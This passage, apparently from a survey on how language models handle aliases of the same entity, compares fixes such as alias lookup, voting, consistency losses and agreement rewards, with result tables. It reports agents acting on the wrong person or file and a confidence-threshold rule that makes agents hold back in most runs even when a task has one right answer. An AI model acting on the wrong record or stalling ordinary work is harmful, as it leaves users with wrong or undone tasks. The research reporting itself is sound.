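The exact table did so well because the test used the same strings that the researchers had just added. It failed to rank the correct place first in 6.3% of cases, and at least half of these misses were unavoidable because 3.4% of the aliases belong to more than one place and only one can be ranked first. The table matches only names that someone has entered, so an entry for "SLC" does not match "SLC metro area".

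Before the update, the encoder already matched 18.2% of the aliases to the right place, compared with 2.2% for the table. After the update, it still failed to rank the right place first for more than a third of the aliases, even though each alias was now in the record. The update also made some places harder to find by their main names, and the share that appeared in the top five fell by 2.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that each place has a single vector of only 64 numbers, which has to represent the new alias as well as the old names. Neither method affected searches for other places.

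The main reason to prefer updating the text would be that one new alias might also help with similar ones, but Li and colleagues did not test this. A linker can also use both methods, checking the table first and using the encoder when there is no exact match.

### When a program acts on the record

A person can ignore a wrong search result, but an agent (a language model that can operate other software) may act on the wrong record before anyone notices.

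Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 simulated office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. The models were Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Amazon Nova Premier and Amazon Nova 2 Lite. They always chose the right tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they used it on the wrong person, file or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Retrieving a list of candidates before acting made no difference.

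The published rates imply that a few kinds of task caused most of the errors. When the models acted directly, 78 of 300 runs went wrong:

- 40 came from eight calendar tasks that depended on timing, where the models often picked an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself;
- 25 came from five tasks where the request fitted several records equally well, so any action counted as wrong;
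- 13 came from tasks where people or projects shared a name.

About a third of the errors were therefore inevitable for a method that couldn't ask a question.

Two other methods let the agent ask. In the simpler one, it acts only if its best candidate e₁ passes two tests:

s(e₁) > τ and s(e₁) − s(e₂) > δ

Here, s is the agent's confidence in a candidate, e₂ is the second-best candidate, and τ and δ are thresholds. Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar 0.85, the best score is above τ but the gap is smaller than δ, so the agent should ask which Alex the user means. In the experiment, the models followed this rule through instructions in the prompt and did not calculate calibrated scores.

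The rule eliminated actions on the wrong record, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. A stricter version, which also required the agent to record evidence for its choice, completed 26.0%. Only five of the 60 tasks could not be resolved without asking, so with the simpler rule the agent held back in 60% of all runs even though the task had a single right answer. The researchers report no unnecessary questions, but they counted these only in tasks where one candidate was plausible from the start.

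Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the action. Opening the wrong document wastes a few seconds, while deleting it or sending it to a customer may be impossible to undo. An agent could therefore use stricter thresholds for deleting and sending than for reading. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rated the risk of each action, but used the ratings only to weigh the errors.

Thresholds can't protect against a false merge. If a pharmacy's system had one record for Revatio and Viagra, an agent looking up "Revatio" would find one high-scoring candidate and could still return the dose for Viagra.

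## Ways to make answers agree across names

A repair can make a model's answers agree across names by correcting wrong answers or by making right answers wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 facts right under both names, 30 right under the canonical name only, and 20 wrong under both. If a repair corrects the 30 alias answers, the model gets 80 facts right under both names. If it makes the 30 canonical answers wrong instead, the model gets only 50 right. In both cases, the two names match in correctness for all 100 facts.

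The most important check on a repair is therefore whether it raised agreement by making more answers correct. Other checks are whether it works for names and entities not used in training, and what else it changed.

### Looking up the usual name

The simplest fix is to add the common name to the question, without changing the model. Saadi and Wang tested this with 2,955 questions about 891 molecules. The questions covered what a drug treats, its target (the molecule in the body it acts on), how it works, and its therapeutic class. The models answered from the SMILES string alone, from the string plus the common name, and from the common name alone.

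| Model | Common name | SMILES | SMILES and name | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 0.6% | 26.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 1.2% | 26.8% | 98.8% |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 24.4% | 2.4% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 97.3% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 14.5% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 96.7% |

The share of the gap closed is the gain from adding the name divided by the difference between results with the common name and with SMILES. All the gain came from right answers, and the method needs no training, so it should work for any molecule in the database. But it can't supply facts the model doesn't know when asked with the common name, and every model still got more than 70% of the questions wrong.

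The lookup made no mistakes in this test, because Saadi and Wang took each name from the benchmark's own records. A real lookup will sometimes return the wrong name, and models tend to use it. When the researchers put a wrong gene symbol beside a protein's code, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B repeated the wrong symbol for 16,283 of 16,388 proteins.

Kim, Ko and Kim (2024), in *DynamicER*, tested a lookup that makes mistakes. They wrote questions about football and replaced the names of players and teams with expressions that fans had recently used on Tumblr. An entity linker then predicted who or what each expression referred to, and the researchers added its prediction to the question. The table gives Llama 3 8B Instruct's average F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answers share with the right ones.

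| Added to the question | Without documents | With documents from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| The linker's guess | 31.9 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to identify the entity first | not tested | 37.7 |

The linker was right for about two thirds of the questions, and its guesses raised the scores only slightly. When the search had found the right documents, a right guess raised scores by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered them by about 1.0. When the search had failed, a right guess added 2.3 points, but a wrong one also added 1.9. So part of the gain probably did not come from identifying the entity. A wrong guess may often have been a related player or team, which could still help the model narrow down the answer. Adding a random name would show how much of the gain comes from the extra sentence alone.

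Kim and colleagues did not report scores for the same questions with the usual names, so it is unclear how much the unfamiliar expressions had lowered accuracy in the first place.

### Having the model supply the name

A model can also try to state the usual name itself, without a database. In the football test, this lowered the score by about 7 points. The scoring may explain some of the drop, because Kim and colleagues graded only the first sentence of each answer. If the model used that sentence to identify the player, the answer that followed didn't count.

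In ChemIDBench, the models named only 0.1% to 12.0% of the molecules from their SMILES strings. The best of them, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, scored 6.6% on medical uses after the researchers inserted its own guesses into the questions. This approach can only help with aliases that the model already recognises, but it may work well for those. For example, GPT-4 stopped treating acetaminophen and Tylenol as different drugs after it was prompted to recall what it knew about them.

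### Searching for documents under several names

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the question before the model answers. A search for "Jack Back" can miss pages that mention only "David Guetta". To fix this, a system can search under every known alias and combine the results, or it can convert all aliases to one name before it searches.

*Augmenting Question Answering with A Hybrid RAG Approach* (2026) describes a system of the second kind. It looks up aliases in a stored list and keeps the longest form, so "Churchill" becomes "Sir Winston Churchill". That rule is risky because the longest name is not always the most familiar. The rule would replace "Pelé" with "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", for example.

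An incomplete alias list can also make a search fail after it finds a page about the right company. In an example from *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), a system had to find the chief executive of the company that created the iPhone. It found a page titled "Apple Computer", but its alias list didn't connect that name to Apple Inc. The system treated the page as one about a different company and never answered the question.

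*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study from Capital One and the University of Maryland, provides better evidence on how much of the disagreement between answers comes from the documents. The study reworded each question in five ways. Llama 3.1 8B answered first with the five best documents for each wording, then with the same five documents for all wordings. Another model judged whether the answers gave the same information.

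| Question set | Overlap between documents | Agreement, separate documents | Agreement, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The overlap is the number of documents two searches share, divided by the total number of distinct documents they found. On TriviaQA, searches using two wordings typically shared two or three of their five documents.

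Using the same documents for every name removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, but average accuracy stayed about the same. Searching under every alias might do better, since it could find relevant pages that a search under one name misses. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of search.

Adding aliases can also bring in the wrong documents. For LinkedIn's place search, Li and colleagues used a language model to propose nicknames and abbreviations, and a separate check to confirm that each one referred to the right place. Limiting the records to confirmed aliases raised ranking quality from 0.913 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Because some names, such as "Alexandria", refer to several places, the system can pass up to five places to the people search, which accepts a match with any of them.

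### Voting across names

A system could also ask the same question under several names and take the most common answer. If yᵢ is the answer under name i, the vote chooses

ŷ = the answer y with the largest Σ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if the answer is y and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and the model has a 60% chance of being right under each of five names, independently. The majority will be right 68% of the time. If the chance under each name is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

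Voting can still help a model that is usually wrong if its wrong answers differ from each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain why voting works when a model attempts the same problem many times. Voting over 40 attempts per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics.

Voting works less well across aliases than across repeated attempts at a question, because a model may give the same default answer for every name it doesn't recognise. If Pythia-12B answered "actor" for two more of David Guetta's pseudonyms, as it did for Jack Back, the vote would replace its right answer, "DJ", with a wrong one. Giving more weight to commonly used names would reduce this risk.

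Voting can do harm even when a model answers the same question repeatedly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems in one family and 65.7% in the other. If a model usually makes the same mistake, voting discards the few attempts that were right.

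Numerical answers can be averaged instead. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this with models that score how much progress a recorded attempt at a task has made. Averaging the scores across several wordings of the task reduced disagreement and error, but noticeable disagreement remained. Like voting, averaging multiplies the number of questions the model has to answer.

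### Training a model to give matching answers

Training could build the link between names into the weights, so that a system needs neither a lookup nor extra questions. Elazar and colleagues published an early method in 2021, with the ParaRel dataset. They penalised BERT-base when different wordings of a fact produced different probabilities for the possible answers. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

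D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

The sum covers every possible answer y. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, including when both favour the same wrong answer. If one wording gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The consistency loss adds both directions for every pair of wordings n and m:

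L_c = Σ [D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

The full loss is

L = λL_c + L_MLM

where L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in missing words, and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss. The researchers trained the model on three relations and tested it on 25 others.

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary loss only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
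| Both losses | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

Training with both losses produced more correct answers, and the improvement carried over to new relations. However, nearly half of the gain in consistency came from the ordinary loss. The trained model did no better than the original on reworded reading-comprehension questions.

More recently, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found a more extreme version of the failure in the last row. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, they trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that reads medical images, to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In one example, which is close to a synonym swap, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" for the same X-ray.

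Training the model only to give matching answers made it answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. With a second loss for wrong answers, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three fewer right answers. That drop could be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss of several points. On 250 questions from another collection of X-rays, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

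### Rewarding agreement across wordings

The Capital One study used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote four answers to each of six wordings. The reward for an answer o is its average similarity to answers to the other wordings:

r(o) = average of sim(o, o′)

Here sim measures how many words two answers share. When the right answer was available, the researchers added a second reward for matching it. They compared the rewards using Qwen 2.5 3B on TriviaQA.

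| Reward | Exactly right | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Using both rewards gave better results on both measures than using either alone. This is good evidence that rewarding agreement can help a model give correct answers, at least when training also rewards accuracy.

The larger Llama 3.1 8B improved too. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 56% to 77% and agreement from 77.8% to 91.3%. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 8% to 23% and agreement from 48.2% to 72.3%. But the model agreed on wrong MuSiQue answers at least as often as before training. With 23% accuracy, no more than about 23% of pairs can agree on a right answer, so at least 49% agreed on an answer graded as wrong, compared with at most 48% before training.

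For questions with long answers, the researchers rewarded only agreement and added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The share of answers that another model judged correct rose from 74% to 78% on one set of questions and fell from 61% to 59% on the other. Agreement rose on both, and a model trained on one set was also more consistent on the other.

Researchers could use the same reward with aliases instead of different wordings. Existing results show that agreement can carry over to new questions, but not whether training a model on some people's aliases would help it handle other people's aliases.

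### Changing the names in the training text

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2025), in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, asked 24 models 130 questions about countries, athletes and organisations, using three names for each. GPT-4's answers agreed across names 91% of the time. Llama 3 8B's agreed only 32% of the time, but its Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, reached 76%. Ordinary chatbot training may therefore make answers more consistent across names, but the comparison is not quite fair because only the Instruct models were also told to answer with just a name.

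The researchers then tried "entity-aware fine-tuning" on GPT-2 XL and OLMo 1B. They trained each model on several versions of 9,501 documents about 28 athletes. In one version, they replaced every alias with the main name, so "CR7" became "Cristiano Ronaldo". In another, they kept the aliases and surrounded each of an athlete's aliases with the same identifying tag, such as "CristianoRonaldo". Other versions had tags for general categories, such as "person".

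| Training text | GPT-2 XL, names | GPT-2 XL, wordings | OLMo 1B, names | OLMo 1B, wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28% | 24% | 13% | 44% |
| Unchanged text | 12% | 30% | 11% | 33% |
| One main name | 29% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| Identifying tags | 38% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| Category tags | 0% | 50% | 6% | 35% |
| Identifying tags and common category tags | 31% | 28% | 22% | 0% |

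The columns show how often answers agreed when only the name or only the wording changed. Adding identifying tags gave GPT-2 XL its highest agreement across names but made OLMo 1B less consistent. Using one main name raised OLMo's agreement across names from 13% to 33% but lowered its agreement across wordings from 44% to 9%.

Mousavi and colleagues consider their results promising, but the results are too mixed to support a recommendation. With only 28 athletes, a few changed answers can move a score by ten points. The researchers did not report accuracy after this training, so the extra agreement could be on wrong teams. They also tested on the same athletes they used in training.

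The opposite approach is to add more aliases to the training text. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) added aliases from Wikidata to the training data of a program that matches statements in text to facts in a database. The program then matched alternative names better, but some other names moderately worse. This result is about linking names to records, and a model that answers from its weights might not benefit as much. A direct test would train a model on passages rewritten to use varied names for some entities, then ask it about other facts under each name.

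### Binding Self-Distillation

Saadi and Wang's fix, Binding Self-Distillation, trains a model to respond to a SMILES string alone the way it already does when also given the common name. The method uses two copies of the same model.

1. The frozen copy reads the SMILES string, the common name and a general phrase, such as "is known for" or "acts on".
2. The trainable copy reads the same text without the name.
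3. Training adjusts the trainable copy to make its prediction for the next token more like the frozen copy's.

With s for the SMILES string, n for the name and u for the phrase, the loss is

L = D(p_frozen(· | s, n, u) ‖ p_trained(· | s, u))

The training data contain no right answers. All of the information comes from what the frozen copy predicts when it has the name.

The original weights stay the same in both copies. Training changes only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and each molecule has its own adapter. Most of the models were trained for 120 steps per molecule, and each step used six phrases from a list of 24. A second loss discouraged changes in the model's predictions for eight other molecules.

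The researchers chose molecules whose medical use each model could already state when given the common name. This left 389 for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, 390 for Qwen2.5-14B and 47 for ChemDFM-v1.5-8B. The table shows accuracy from SMILES alone, before and after training.

| Kind of fact | ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | ChemDFM-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | 2.1% → 51.4% | 4.1% → 13.6% | 25.5% → 42.6% |
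| Target | 0.0% → 27.6% | 1.4% → 43.6% | 5.1% → 23.1% |
| Mechanism | 0.0% → 5.0% | 0.6% → 20.8% | 17.1% → 12.2% |
| Therapeutic class | 3.3% → 11.4% | 0.0% → 10.3% | 6.8% → 13.6% |
| Right answers per molecule, out of up to four | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.06 → 0.73 | 0.51 → 0.85 |

When the question included the common name, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave 1.01 right answers per molecule. The adapters achieved 86% of the gain available from looking up the name. For Qwen2-72B, the adapters raised right answers per molecule from 0.01 to 0.85, which is 63% of the gain from adding the name (1.34 right answers).

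These improvements are much larger than those from knowledge editing, and they came from an increase in correct answers. The training phrases did not include the test questions, but some contained clues to the same kinds of fact, so the test doesn't show that the link helps with every sort of question.

Other abilities changed little. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave the same answer about benzene rings in 94.1% of checks. Its accuracy on similar molecules was 75.9% before training and 76.2% after. These accuracy figures almost certainly come from questions that used common names, since the model could answer so few from SMILES. Aspirin's adapter may therefore still make the model state aspirin's use for other SMILES strings. Asking about the similar molecules by SMILES, with aspirin's adapter in place, would show whether it does.

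The main practical problem is that each molecule has its own adapter. To answer a question about a SMILES string, a system would first have to find the right one. A table that matches strings to adapters could just as easily give the common name, which works better. Binding Self-Distillation is valuable mainly as evidence that training can create the missing link. It would become practical if an adapter trained on some molecules also worked for others, but Saadi and Wang leave this for future work.

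### When agreement spreads an error

The main objection to all of these methods is that they can make answers consistent by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. For example, Pythia-12B wrongly answers "boxer" for George Clanton but answers correctly for his alias "Mirror Kisses". A repair that copied "boxer" to the alias would make both answers wrong.

In the pilot for RedirectQA, copying every answer from the canonical name would have corrected 2,821 of the alias answers and made 608 correct ones wrong. Accuracy would have improved overall, but about one change in six would have been for the worse. Binding Self-Distillation carries the same risk, because the trainable copy learns the frozen copy's mistakes along with its knowledge.

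Training a model to give the same answer under different names also removes a warning. If a model gives different answers under two names, at least one of them is usually wrong, and a user who notices can check. After training, the model may give the same wrong answer under both names.

One reply is to reward right answers more than agreement. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions whose options appear in different orders. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the reward is

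reward = accuracy + λ × agreement

where each part is +1 or −1. A wrong answer that agrees with the others scores −1 + λ, and a right answer that disagrees scores 1 − λ. As long as λ is below 1, the right answer gets the higher reward. This requires an answer key, which is easy to get for Wikidata facts but not for many of the questions people ask.

Without an answer key, a penalty for drifting from the original model can at least prevent a collapse like MedGemma's, where every answer became "Yes", but it can't correct errors that the original model already makes under every name.

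The Capital One researchers also argue that agreement is valuable in itself. Two customers who ask a bank in slightly different words how to close a savings account should not get different instructions, even if both sets are valid. This is a good reason to reward agreement where several answers are acceptable, but not a reason to make a wrong answer more consistent.

A related danger is training on names that don't refer to the same thing. Mousavi and colleagues treated "Mitsubishi Motors" and "Mitsubishi Group" as two names for Mitsubishi when they asked who runs it. Mitsubishi Motors is only one of the group's companies, so a model that names a different person for each may be right. Similarly, a model trained to give the same answers about Revatio and Viagra would stop distinguishing between their approved uses.

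When two names should get different answers, an accuracy reward helps only if the answer key has a separate answer for each name. It is safer to check in advance whether each pair of names should get the same answer to the question being asked. Training could also include questions where the answers should differ and reward the model for answering them differently.
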